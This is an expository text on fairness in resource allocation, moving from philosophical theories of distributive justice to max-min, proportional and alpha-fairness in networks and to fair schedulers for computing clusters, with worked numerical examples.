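People sometimes defend maximin as a form of equality, but it avoids an objection that equality faces. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) compares (1, 10) with (1, 1). A strict egalitarian prefers (1, 1) because it is more equal, although it makes one person much worse off and helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians can reply that (1, 1) is better in one respect but worse overall, but they then need a value other than equality to explain why it is worse.

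Maximin is indifferent between the benefits (1, 10) and (1, 1) because the smallest benefit is 1 in both, so it gives no reason to level down. Leximin prefers (1, 10). The leveling-down objection does apply to the min-max ratio, the Jain index and the Gini coefficient, which all rate (1, 1) as more equal.

On the priority view, which Parfit made prominent, a gain matters more the less its recipient has, but a large enough gain to someone better off can outweigh it. One way to calculate this is to apply a function that rises ever more slowly to each person's benefit and add the results. With square roots, Hammond's pair (2, 3) and (1, 10) score 3.15 and 4.16, so (1, 10), which has the larger total benefit, ranks higher. A function that gives much stronger priority to the worse-off, minus one divided by the benefit, scores them −0.83 and −1.10 and favours (2, 3). Yet even this function ranks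 (1, 100, 100) above (1.2, 2, 2), by −1.02 to −1.83, because the worst-off person's gain of 0.2 does not outweigh losses of 98 to each of the other two.

This compromise needs more information than the theorems allow. If everyone's benefit rises by 10, the pair becomes (12, 13) and (11, 20), and the same function now ranks the second higher. The user must therefore know where zero is. Kilowatt-hours and megabits have a natural zero, but it is less clear that well-being does. The user must also choose how steep the priority should be, which the view does not specify.

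Threshold views, also called sufficiency views and associated with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, hold that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Kuppler and colleagues point out that few people worry about the gap between millionaires and billionaires. The difficulty is deciding how much is enough. If 2 units are enough, (2, 3) leaves nobody short and (1, 10) leaves one person short. If enough means 5, (2, 3) leaves both people short, by 5 units in total, while (1, 10) leaves one person short by 4. The higher threshold therefore favors (1, 10), which gives the worst-off person less. Restricted utility, the strongest rival to Rawls's principle, combines a threshold with the average, so it shares this difficulty. But it also protects people from destitution without giving up large gains for small ones, an advantage Rawls never fully answered.

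### Desert

The meritocratic alternative is that people should get what they deserve. Kuppler and colleagues list contribution, effort and sacrifice as three common grounds for deserving a share of a joint product. They illustrate the competing theories with an employment agency that has too few training places. An egalitarian agency would try to serve all jobseekers equally. An agency that followed a threshold view would give places to those below a set level of resources, while one that followed the priority view would give them first to those in greatest hardship. An agency that rewarded desert might favour those who had contributed most to public welfare. Maximin does not depend on contributions, so it matched desert on allocation B only by coincidence.

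Rawls rejected moral desert as a basis for distribution for two reasons. People do not deserve the talents they were born with or the families they were born into, and these affect how much they can contribute. Citizens with different religions and philosophies also cannot agree on what makes a person morally deserving, and no government could measure desert even if they did. Kuppler and colleagues add a practical version of the first reason, that nobody can reliably separate how much of a worker's output comes from talent and how much comes from effort. Defenders of desert answer that rewarding people for what they do treats them as responsible for their actions.

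Rawls replaced moral desert with legitimate expectations. People who do what the public rules reward are entitled to the reward, provided that the rules are just. Such rules can include higher pay for scarce skills, because it covers the cost of training and encourages work that benefits others. Rawls's objection is therefore to desert as a standard for choosing the rules. If members of a solar scheme publish a formula that rewards investment and then pay according to it, they are honouring an entitlement. But under the difference principle, whether they should have adopted that formula depends on how it affects the members who get least.

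## Data flows sharing the links of a network

A data network consists of links that join computers and switches. Each link has a capacity, the most data it can carry per second. A flow is a stream of data that follows a path across one or more links, and its rate is the amount of data it delivers per second. Flows are the participants, and a flow's benefit is its rate. A set of rates is feasible if the rates of the flows on each link add up to no more than the link's capacity.

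Network engineers adopted leximin without relying on Rawls's argument about outcomes that people could not accept. Gafni and Bertsekas (1984) designed a method for controlling the rates of calls on voice and data networks. They wanted a fair division that did not depend on how far apart the two ends of a call were. Two calls of the same priority should get the same rate if rate can be moved from one to the other without overloading a link or slowing a third call. They therefore applied leximin to the calls' rates.

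### Water-filling and bottleneck links

Networking has a precise definition of max-min fair rates. They are feasible rates at which no flow can gain unless another flow loses whose rate was already the same or lower. Water-filling finds them as follows:

1. Start every flow at zero.
2. Raise all the rates together until at least one link is full.
3. Freeze every flow that crosses a full link.
4. Raise the remaining flows together until another link fills up, freeze the flows on it, and continue until every flow is frozen.

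Radunović and Le Boudec illustrate the procedure with two flows. The first flow has its own link of capacity 7, the second has its own link of capacity 3, and both then cross a shared link of capacity 8. The rates rise together until they reach 3, when the second flow's own link is full. The first flow's rate then rises to 5, when the shared link is full, so the result is (5, 3). Splitting the shared link equally would reserve 4 for each flow, but the second could use only 3.

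*Controlling Networks*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, gives a larger example in which five flows cross a network whose links each have capacity 1. Three of the flows share a link, and their rates stop rising at 1/3. One of those three also shares a second link with a fourth flow, whose rate can therefore rise to 2/3. The fifth flow's rate rises to 1. This is three times the lowest rate, but slowing the fifth flow would not help any of the others.

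Engineers can adapt the procedure to unequal claims. The rate of a flow with twice the priority rises twice as fast. If some flows have guaranteed minimum rates, every flow starts at its minimum and only the lowest rates rise. If a source cannot use more than a certain rate, its flow's rate stops rising there, as though the flow crossed an extra link of that capacity.

The usual proof that the result is max-min fair relies on bottlenecks. A link is a bottleneck for a flow if the link is full and no other flow on it is faster. If every flow has a bottleneck, giving one flow more means giving less to another flow on its bottleneck link, because that link is already full. The other flow was no faster to begin with. A flow can therefore gain only if another flow with the same rate or a lower one loses, which is the definition of max-min fairness.

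Conversely, every flow in a max-min fair division has a bottleneck. If a flow had none, each link on its path would have either spare capacity or a faster flow. An engineer could then raise the flow's rate slightly by using the spare capacity and slowing only faster flows, so the division would not be max-min fair. Water-filling gives every flow a bottleneck because a flow freezes only when a link on its path fills up. No flow on that link is faster at that moment, since the flows still rising all have the same rate and those that froze earlier have rates no higher.

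Water-filling needs a central computer that knows every path, and it must restart whenever a flow begins or ends. In a method that Gafni and Bertsekas intended to run continuously, the source of each call regularly receives information about congestion along its path and adjusts its own rate, and the total on each link always stays within capacity. Columbia University describes a related scheme in which each source may take up to a fixed fraction of the capacity that the other flows leave unused on a link. With five flows on a link of capacity 1 and a fraction of 0.9, each settles at 0.196, just below the equal share of 0.2. But the link is then nearly full, so a message takes about 46 times as long as on an empty link. Reducing the fraction to 0.5 cuts this to 6 times and lowers each rate to 0.167.

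### When a max-min fair division exists

Earlier proofs that max-min fair rates exist each covered one kind of network. Radunović and Le Boudec showed that existence depends only on the shape of the set of feasible divisions. A max-min fair division exists whenever this set is closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two feasible divisions is also feasible. One also exists when each participant's benefit is a continuous, increasing function of its rate in such a set, even if the resulting set of benefits is not convex. A set has at most one max-min fair division, which is also its only leximin division.

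A leximin division is not always max-min fair in the networking sense. Radunović and Le Boudec gave an artificial example in which the leximin division is (3, 1) and another possible division is (1, 2). The division (3, 1) is not max-min fair because the second participant could go from 1 to 2 by taking only from the first, who has more. The division (1, 2) is not max-min fair either, because the first participant could gain by taking only from the second, who has more.

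Parfit's three constitutions for colonial India have the same structure. Leximin selects (115, 140), but (120, 110) would give the Indians 5 more while taking only from the better-off British. None of the three is max-min fair by the networking definition, which depends on how each participant's share changes between divisions, whereas leximin depends only on the sorted shares. Radunović and Le Boudec knew of no real network with a feasible set like their artificial ones, so engineers can usually ignore the difference, but people choosing among a few indivisible plans cannot.

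The existence result also applies to burdens if each is treated as a negative benefit. A set of burdens is min-max fair if no burden can be reduced without increasing another that is already at least as large. For example, suppose two servers send parts of a video to one viewer, who needs a total rate of at least 7. The link capacities are again 7 for the first server, 3 for the second and 8 for the link they share. The min-max fair loads are 4 for the first server and 3 for the second. An equal split would require 3.5 from each, which exceeds the capacity of the second server's link.

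Water-filling fails in this example because it looks for the lowest equal load for both servers, and no equal load meets the viewer's needs within the second server's limit. It works reliably only when a participant can always take less without making the division infeasible, a property that economists call free disposal. Here, if one server does less, the other may have to do more. Radunović and Le Boudec give a more general procedure called max-min programming. For burdens, it finds the lowest ceiling that all the loads can stay under, without requiring them to be equal, fixes the loads that cannot go below that ceiling, and repeats the process for the rest. In this example the first ceiling is 4, which determines both loads. The procedure needs up to one linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, for each participant. Water-filling takes much less computation because each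 step only checks which limit is reached first.

In another example, the result depends on whether the participants are paths or users. One user can send data over two paths, a direct one and one that shares a link with a second user's only path. All links have capacity 1. If the paths are the participants, the two paths on the shared link get 0.5 each and the direct path gets 1, so the first user has 1.5 in total and the second has 0.5. If the users are the participants, the first user can use only the direct path, and both users get 1.

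### One long flow and nine short ones

Max-min fairness can greatly reduce total throughput when one flow uses many more links than the others. Columbia University's notes describe a line of n links with one long flow that crosses all of them and one short flow on each. With nine links of capacity 1, there are ten flows. If the long flow's rate is x, each short flow can have a rate of 1 − x, and the total throughput is 9 − 8x.

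| Division | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Largest total | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Proportional fairness maximises log x + 9 log(1 − x). At the maximum, 1/x equals 9/(1 − x), so the long flow's share, x, is 0.1. Equivalently, a division is proportionally fair if moving to any other feasible division produces percentage changes that add up to zero or less. The max-min division fails this test, because moving from it to the proportional one reduces the long flow's share by 80 per cent but increases the share of each of the nine short flows by 80 per cent.

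The allocation with the highest total throughput gives the long flow nothing, yet it scores 0.90 on the Jain index, which was first developed for networks. Max-min fairness guarantees the long flow a share, but each 0.1 it gains reduces the short flows' combined throughput by 0.9.

Under proportional fairness, the long flow gets a ninth of a short flow's rate but uses the same total link capacity. It takes 0.1 units on each of nine links, or 0.9 in total, and a short flow takes 0.9 on one link. *Rate control for communication networks*, a 1998 paper by Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan, connected this kind of division to prices. Each link has a "shadow price", which reflects how much the users would gain from a little more capacity there, and a flow's price is the sum of the shadow prices of the links on its path.

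Suppose that each link in the example charges a price p per unit of rate and that each user spends 1. A short flow gets 1/p, and the long flow, which pays on nine links, gets 1/(9p). The links are full when p is 10/9, which gives the proportionally fair rates of 0.9 and 0.1. If the long flow's user instead spends 9, or 1 for each link, the price rises to 2 and all ten flows get the max-min rate of 0.5.

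The prices also maximise total utility, provided that each user's utility rises more and more slowly as their rate increases. ICIR's web page *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion* summarises this condition from a 1997 paper by Kelly. Each user buys rate until another unit is worth no more than its price, which in the example is 9p for the long flow's user and p for each short flow's user. Giving a unit to the long flow takes one from each of nine short flows, so the transfer would not raise total utility.

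Charging for resources also removes an incentive to split flows. If the long flow's user opened nine parallel flows, each link would carry ten flows, and max-min fairness would give each flow 0.1. That user would have 0.9 in total, while every other user would have 0.1. If the user had to divide the same payment among the nine flows, splitting would not increase their total.

Kelly's case is strongest when users can choose what to send and can afford to pay for it. Gafni and Bertsekas had a reason to ignore distance, since a user whose relative lives nine links away did not design the network. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so the total utility that these prices maximise gives rich users more influence. The example cannot settle whether the long flow is entitled to an equal rate or an equal share of the capacity, because each answer depends on a different view of what the users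 are dividing.

The same disagreement arises on a single wireless channel. In Columbia University's example, one user is close to their destination and can send 56 megabits per second, while another is far away and can send only 1. If each uses the channel half the time, they get 28 and 0.5. To get equal rates, the distant user must have the channel about 98 per cent of the time, which gives each user 0.98. This nearly doubles the distant user's rate but cuts the nearby user's by over 96 per cent.

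### One parameter for the whole range

Engineers who find max-min fairness too costly and the largest total too harsh can choose something in between. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, generalised proportional fairness so that it could also come as close as anyone likes to max-min fairness. Their protocols use only information available to the computers at the ends of a path. The family of rules is now known as alpha-fairness. It selects the feasible division that maximises the sum of

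U(x) = x^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or log x if α = 1,

over all participants, where x is a participant's benefit and α is zero or more.

When α is 0, U(x) is x, and the rule maximises total benefit. Princeton University's *TCP Congestion Control* lists the other standard cases: proportional fairness at 1, a rule based on the harmonic mean at 2, and max-min fairness as α goes to infinity. The previous section illustrated the priority view with two functions from this family, the square root, which corresponds to α = 0.5, and minus one divided by the benefit, which corresponds to α = 2.

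The parameter α sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone with less. A small gain to a participant who has x is weighted by 1/x^α, so if one participant has half as much as another, a gain to the first counts 2^α times as much. This is twice as much when α is 1, four times when it is 2 and 1,024 times when it is 10. As α increases without limit, so does the ratio of the worse-off participant's weight to the other's, however small the difference between them, which is why the limit is max-min fairness.

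In the nine-link network, the long flow's rate is 1/(1 + 9^(1/α)) for any α above zero.

| α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total | Loss from the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.988 | 8.90 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 7 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.445 | 0.555 | 5.44 | 40% |
| no limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 44% |

The first increases in the parameter above zero help the long flow with little loss of total throughput. Raising it from 0 to 1 gives the long flow a tenth of every link and reduces the total by 9 per cent, while raising it from 2 to 10 gives the flow another 0.195 of every link and reduces the total by a further 17 per cent.

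Ordinary Internet traffic behaves roughly like the α = 2 member of this family. TCP, the protocol that controls most transfers, gives a flow a rate inversely proportional to its round-trip time and to the square root of the fraction of its packets lost, according to ICIR. If each of the nine links loses the same small fraction of packets, the long flow loses nine times as large a fraction as a short flow does. With equal round-trip times, it therefore gets a third of the short flow's rate, or 0.25 against 0.75, which is the division for α = 2. A real long path usually has a longer round trip too, which would reduce its rate further. TCP Vegas, a variant, corresponds to the logarithm and so to proportional fairness, according to Princeton University.

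With alpha-fairness, engineers can calculate how much total throughput is lost at each value of α. To choose a value, they still have to decide how much that throughput is worth compared with the long flow's rate.

### The price of fairness in the worst case

The loss in the last column of the table is the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total.

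In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis asked how much efficiency could be lost by allocating resources fairly, with air traffic as a motivating example. Delays cost US passenger airlines about 10 billion dollars in the year to September 2008. Researchers had designed many schedules to reduce that cost, but most had gone unused, ostensibly because some airlines would have been worse off.

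Their main result assumes that the set of possible benefits is closed, bounded and convex, and that every participant could get the same maximum benefit if served alone. With n participants, the fraction of the maximum total benefit lost is then at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness and at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness.

| Participants | Max-min fairness, equal maximums | Proportional fairness, equal maximums | Either rule, unequal maximums |
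|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 90% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% | 99% |

The last column comes from *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* by Cao, Ding and Granot. The paper also lowers the limit for proportional fairness with two participants from 8.6 to 6.7 per cent. The original formula is exact only when n is a perfect square, though the correction is tiny for ten participants.

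The proof for max-min fairness starts by scaling the benefits so that each participant's maximum is 1. Let φ be the highest level that all n participants can reach together, so the max-min total is at least nφ. Because the set is convex, there are weights for the participants that add up to 1 and for which no feasible division has a weighted sum above φ. Each participant can reach 1, so no single weight exceeds φ. A planner who wants the largest total therefore serves the participants with the smallest weights first, until the weighted sum reaches φ. The weights of those left unserved add up to at least 1 − φ, so there are at least (1 − φ)/φ of them. The largest total is then at most n − (1 − φ)/φ, and comparing this with nφ gives the greatest loss when φ is 2/(n + 1).

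Real networks can reach this limit. For example, if five links of capacity 1 each carry one short flow and four long flows cross all five links, max-min fairness gives each of the nine flows 0.2, a total of 1.8. Serving only the short flows gives a total of 5, so the loss is 64 per cent, exactly the limit for nine participants. The earlier network with one long flow loses 44 per cent, below the limit of 67 per cent for ten. To reach the limit for proportional fairness with 100 flows, a network needs ten links, ten short flows and 90 long ones.

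These results require convexity. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of two participants who can either split a resource, for a tiny benefit ε each, or give it all to one of them, who then gets a benefit of 1. Max-min fairness requires the split and loses 1 − 2ε of the total, or 98 per cent if ε is 0.01. Strong interference between radio transmitters can produce this kind of choice. If expected benefits are what matter, tossing a coin for the whole resource restores convexity, since each participant can expect 0.5 and the expected total is still 1. Harsanyi and a planner who applies maximin to final outcomes disagreed over the same kind of lottery.

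The assumption of equal maximums matters just as much. When maximums are unequal, Bertsimas and colleagues apply max-min fairness to the fraction of their own maximum that each participant gets. This version follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, and changing the units of a participant's benefit does not affect the result. Proportional fairness generalises John Nash's bargaining rule, which has the same property. The two bargaining rules respond differently when the options change. Removing options that Nash's rule did not select leaves its choice unchanged. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, if one of two participants can get more at every level of benefit for the other, and the other's maximum stays the same, the first never ends up with less. No rule can have both of these properties and also meet the basic requirements that the two rules share.

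On the wireless channel with speeds of 56 and 1, users who get equal fractions of their maximum speeds also get equal time. Their speeds are then 28 and 0.5, and the loss is 49.1 per cent of the largest total, 56. For these two maximums, Bertsimas and colleagues' formula limits the loss to 54.8 per cent. Cao and colleagues' limit is 49.1 per cent, which this channel reaches. They proved that their limit is attainable for any set of maximums. The loss is largest when one of n participants has a maximum far larger than all the others. That participant gets about 1/n of its maximum, the others add almost nothing, and the loss approaches 1 − 1/n.

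These limits are not guaranteed when a network equalises the rates themselves. On the same channel, giving each user 0.98 megabits per second loses 96.5 per cent of the largest possible total, although there are only two users and the set is convex. If the distant user could send only 0.1 megabits per second, the loss would be 99.6 per cent. Before relying on the 11 per cent limit for max-min fairness between two users, an engineer must therefore check that both could reach the same maximum.

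Dividing each participant's benefit by their maximum is harmless if benefits only record how each person ranks their own options. Cao and colleagues point out that it is a problem when the units mean something in themselves, as with years of healthy life after a kidney transplant. Two patients who each get half of their own maximum might gain ten years and one year respectively. A rule based on shares of the maximum treats them as equal, while a rule based on years treats the second patient as worse off.

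### Random benefits and indivisible channels

A network's users may be nothing like the worst case. In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) studied indivisible items such as radio channels, whose quality varies from user to user. They assumed that each user's benefit from each channel is an independent random draw from the same distribution. Under some further conditions, they proved that the price of max-min fairness falls to zero as the system grows.

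In the simplest case, there are N users and N channels, and each user gets one channel. For any threshold τ, we can draw a line between a user and a channel whenever that user would get at least τ from it. Every user can get at least τ exactly when these lines let us pair each user with a different channel, which is called a perfect matching. The max-min division is therefore a perfect matching at the highest τ for which one exists, and a computer can find it efficiently by testing thresholds. When there are more channels than users, finding the exact max-min division is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for every case.

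With random benefits, each line is present independently with probability p. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in the 1960s that a perfect matching goes from very unlikely to very likely as p rises past (ln N)/N. The main obstacle is a user or channel with no lines. Each user has no lines with probability about e^(−pN), so the expected number of such users is about N × e^(−pN), which equals 1 when p is (ln N)/N.

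The worst-off user's benefit is therefore close to

F⁻¹(1 − ln N/N),

the benefit that a random draw exceeds with probability ln N/N. With 100 users this probability is 4.6 per cent, so even the worst-off gets a channel about as good as the top 4.6 per cent of draws. With 1,000 users it is 0.7 per cent. In a larger system, each user has more channels to choose from, and that more than makes up for the larger number of people to satisfy.

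To bound the loss, Glazner and Leshem compared this minimum with the largest total, found by giving each channel to whoever values it most. The average benefit in that division is close to the value that a random draw from the distribution of benefits exceeds with probability 1/N. If the distribution has an upper limit, the minimum and the average both approach it, so even the worst-off user ends up near the average. If the distribution is unbounded but light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare enough, the minimum and the average become nearly equal in proportion. One example is the exponential distribution, a common model of signal quality on fading radio channels.

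The system size needed depends heavily on the distribution. For benefits spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss with 100 users is at most about 4 per cent by the formula. For exponential benefits, the worst-off of N users gets about ln N − ln ln N, or 3.1 with 100 users, while the largest total averages 5.2 per user. The loss is then at most about 41 per cent, and the upper limit is still 22 per cent with a million users. The true loss is smaller, because most users get more than the worst-off. In simulations with 1,000 random trials for each system size, Glazner and Leshem found that the worst-off user's benefit approached the formula, but warned that the two benchmarks can converge "remarkably slowly" for unbounded distributions.

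The result about total benefit does not cover heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few draws are enormous. When each user gets one channel, the formula for the worst-off user's benefit still holds for many of these distributions. But the benefit that a draw exceeds with probability 1/N grows much faster than the worst-off user's benefit in these cases, so the comparison no longer shows that the loss disappears.

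The proof extends to systems with a fixed number of channels per user. A different argument applies when a fixed number of users share a growing number of channels. Giving each channel to the user who benefits most from it maximizes the total benefit. Since all users are statistically alike, each gets about the same number of channels, of about the same quality. This allocation is therefore almost perfectly fair even though it ignores fairness, provided that the benefits have a finite mean and variance.

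All of this depends on two assumptions: a channel that is bad for one user is good for another, and every user has some good channels. A user in a basement may have a poor signal on every channel. If that user's identity is known, the users' benefits no longer follow the same distribution. If any user could be the one in the basement, the distribution can be the same for everyone, but one user's benefits on different channels are no longer independent. Glazner and Leshem leave both cases to future work.

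Large losses return when a participant needs a lot of capacity for each unit of benefit, whichever resources it uses. Suppose 57 channels are each worth 56 to one user and 1 to another. Max-min fairness gives one channel to the first user and 56 to the second, so each has a benefit of 56. The total is 112, compared with 3,192 if the first user had every channel. The loss is 96.5 per cent, the same as on the shared wireless channel, and adding more channels of the same kind would not reduce it. The long flow in the nine-link network is similar because it needs capacity on every link, and no choice of link would let it be served with little capacity.

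## Users sharing a computing cluster

A computing cluster is a set of machines on which several users, such as research groups or the departments of a company, run their programs. Users have often each paid for part of the cluster and could take that part back, so a user who would do better alone has a reason to leave. In the previous section, no part of the network belonged to the data flows sharing it, and each flow needed only link capacity. A program in a cluster needs both processors and memory, and its needs can change within minutes.

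Max-min fairness is common in schedulers, the software that decides whose work runs next. In *Dynamic Proportional Sharing*, Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues (2018) cite as examples two schedulers for Hadoop and one for Spark, both widely used systems for processing large data sets. They judge such rules by efficiency and two other requirements. A rule has sharing incentives if every user benefits at least as much from joining the pool as from using only their own part of it. It is strategyproof if no user can gain by misreporting what they need.

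With one resource and fixed needs, max-min fairness meets both requirements. Suppose three users own equal parts of a processor and one of them wants only 20 per cent of it. Water-filling gives that user 20 per cent and the others 40 per cent each, which is more than the third that each owns. A user who asks for more than they need gains, at best, capacity they cannot use.

Users may cheat a scheduler that lacks this protection. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a cloud provider that set separate quotas for two stages of data processing, called map and reduce. Some users found that the map quota was low and ran their map work in the reduce slots. A search company promised dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 per cent of the time, and users wrote loops that only kept the processors running.

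### Processors and memory

Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness in 2011 to extend max-min fairness to several resources. A user's dominant resource is the one their tasks need most, relative to the total supply. Their dominant share is the fraction of that resource they receive, and the rule applies max-min fairness to these shares.

"Dominant Resource Fairness: Fair Allocation of Multiple Resource Types" gives an example in which two users share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory. Memory is therefore user 1's dominant resource, meaning the one of which the user needs the largest share. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so user 2's dominant resource is processors.

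If user 1 runs y tasks and user 2 runs z, equal dominant shares require 2y/9 = z/3, which means y = 1.5z. Together they use y + 3z = 4.5z processors, so the nine processors run out when z is 2. User 1 runs 3 tasks on 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, and user 2 runs 2 tasks on 6 processors and 2 gigabytes. Both have two thirds of their dominant resource. Four gigabytes stay idle because no processors are left to run more tasks. If each user had half of the cluster, user 1 could run only 2.25 tasks and user 2 only 1.5, counting parts of tasks.

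A scheduler can reach the same division without solving equations by always starting the next task for the user with the smallest dominant share. If it begins with user 1, the dominant shares go from (2/9, 0) to (2/9, 3/9), (4/9, 3/9), (4/9, 6/9) and finally (6/9, 6/9), when no processors are left.

A simpler rule, which Ghodsi and colleagues call asset fairness, adds up each user's percentages of all the resources and equalises the totals. It can violate the sharing incentive by leaving a user worse off than with an equal split of the cluster. Suppose a cluster has 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes, and each of user 2's needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. Under asset fairness, user 1 runs 15 tasks and user 2 runs 20. User 1 gets only 43 per cent of each resource, but could run 17.5 tasks with half the cluster.

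Economists might instead give each user half of everything and let them trade in a competitive market. In the original example, trading leads to about 4.1 tasks for user 1 and 1.6 for user 2. This is also the proportionally fair division, and it uses all the memory. But if user 2 pretends to need 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1, user 2 gets enough processors for 1.8 tasks. Under dominant resource fairness, user 2 gains nothing from the same lie, because processors are still user 2's dominant resource and the first to run out.

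Adding resources can hurt a user under dominant resource fairness. If the cluster had 36 gigabytes instead of 18, user 1's tasks would each need 1/9 of the memory and 1/9 of the processors. Equal dominant shares would then mean 4.5 tasks for user 1 and 1.5 for user 2, half a task fewer than before. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no rule that is Pareto efficient and guarantees each of n users 1/n of at least one resource can always avoid such losses.

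Dominant resource fairness can greatly reduce users' total benefit. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) measures each user's benefit by the dominant share they can use, and shows that with m resources, dominant resource fairness sometimes achieves only about 1/m of the largest possible total. Suppose one of 100 users needs only processors, another needs only memory, and the other 98 need both in equal proportions. Giving all the processors to the first user and all the memory to the second produces a total of 2. Dominant resource fairness gives every user a dominant share of 1/99, for a total of about 1.01.

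Any rule that satisfies sharing incentives would cause a similar loss in the example. It must entitle each of the 98 users to a hundredth of both resources, which leaves only 2 per cent of each for the specialists. Parkes and colleagues prove that the worst case is also about the same for any strategyproof rule and for any envy-free rule, under which no user would prefer another's allocation.

They also studied tasks that cannot run in part. For such tasks, no strategyproof rule can both be Pareto efficient and provide sharing incentives. They therefore proposed a rule that is not strategyproof. It allocates resources one task at a time, each time keeping the largest share that any user holds of any resource as small as possible. This applies min-max fairness to shares of resources instead of burdens.

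### Needs that change over time

The remaining results concern a single resource, such as processors, and users whose needs change over time. In *Karma*, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) examined records from Google and the cloud database company Snowflake. For 40 to 70 per cent of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the mean.

Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, model such a cluster as a series of rounds. In each round, user i contributes a fixed endowment eᵢ to the pool, states a demand and receives an allocation. Every unit up to the demand is worth 1 to the user, and further units are worth nothing. A scheduler can apply max-min fairness to these rounds in two ways:

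- Static max-min fairness treats each round alone. It applies leximin to each user's allocation in that round divided by their endowment.
- Dynamic max-min fairness does the same with each user's cumulative allocation, counting all rounds so far.

In Zahedi and Freeman's example, three users each contribute 1 unit per round for three rounds. Each wants 6 units in total, but user 3 wants all 6 in the last round.

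| User | Demand by round | Benefit alone | Static rule | Lending rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 6 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |

Under the static rule, users 1 and 2 borrow user 3's units for two rounds and never repay them. User 3 is no worse off for joining, since working alone would also have brought 1 unit. The lending rule, which Zahedi and Freeman call LendRecoup, gives user 3 the whole pool in the last round, so each user ends with 3 units.

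Users can end up with equal totals without gaining equally from sharing. Alone, the users would have had 3, 3 and 1 units, so cooperation adds 2 units to the total under either rule. The borrowers divide those 2 units under the static rule, while the lender receives both under the lending rule. Sharing the gain equally would result in totals of 3.67, 3.67 and 1.67, which neither rule produces.

The dynamic rule also gives (3, 3, 3) here, but it can leave a user worse off than they would be alone. In a ten-round example from Freeman and colleagues, three users each contribute 3 units per round. In each of the first nine rounds they want 1, 2 and 6 units, and all of them get what they want. In the tenth round they want 9, 9 and 6. The dynamic rule gives the entire pool to user 1, who has received the least so far (9 units, against 18 and 54). User 2 gets nothing in the round when they need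 the most, even though they took only 2 of the 3 units they contributed in each earlier round.

| User | Alone | Static rule | Dynamic rule | LendRecoup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 | 18 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 57 | 54 | 54 |

The dynamic rule produces the largest minimum, 18, but user 2 would have had 21 alone. It gives user 1 priority for having a small cumulative allocation, even though user 1 had little only because they wanted little. LendRecoup splits the last round's pool between users 1 and 2, who had both lent units to user 3, and all three end up better off than they would be alone.

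The dynamic rule is not strategyproof either. Freeman and colleagues consider three users who each contribute 1 unit in each of three rounds. User 1 wants 3 units every time, user 2 wants 3 in rounds 1 and 3, and user 3 wants 3 in round 2. If user 1 is honest, they receive 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125 units, or 3.375 in total. If user 1 claims to need nothing in round 1, user 2 takes all 3 units and so has low priority in round 3. User 1 then receives 0, 1.5 and 2.25 units, or 3.75 in total.

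The static rule avoids both problems. What a user reports in one round has no effect on later rounds, so the rule is strategyproof over many rounds, just as it is in one. Any user could secure their own endowment in every round by asking for exactly that much. Since reporting honestly is always at least as good as any other report, an honest user does at least as well as they would alone.

Strategyproofness and sharing incentives depend on spare capacity being worthless to its owner. Freeman and colleagues point out that a user who has finished their queue might still run copies of tasks in case some fail. Suppose two users each contribute 1 unit, and user 1 urgently needs 2 while user 2 would benefit only slightly from 1. An efficient rule gives both units to user 1. User 2 then loses the small benefit they would have had alone, and could recover it by pretending to need the unit. In this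 setting, no efficient rule can be strategyproof or have sharing incentives.

### Credits for lending

Karma, Vuppalapati and colleagues' scheduler, keeps a record of past lending. Each user has a fair share of the pool, and the operator chooses a fraction α of that share to guarantee in every round. Everyone receives free credits for the unguaranteed part. Users earn another credit for each unit of their guaranteed share that somebody else borrows, and spend one for each unit they take beyond their guarantee. When there is too little for everyone, the users with the most credits borrow first.

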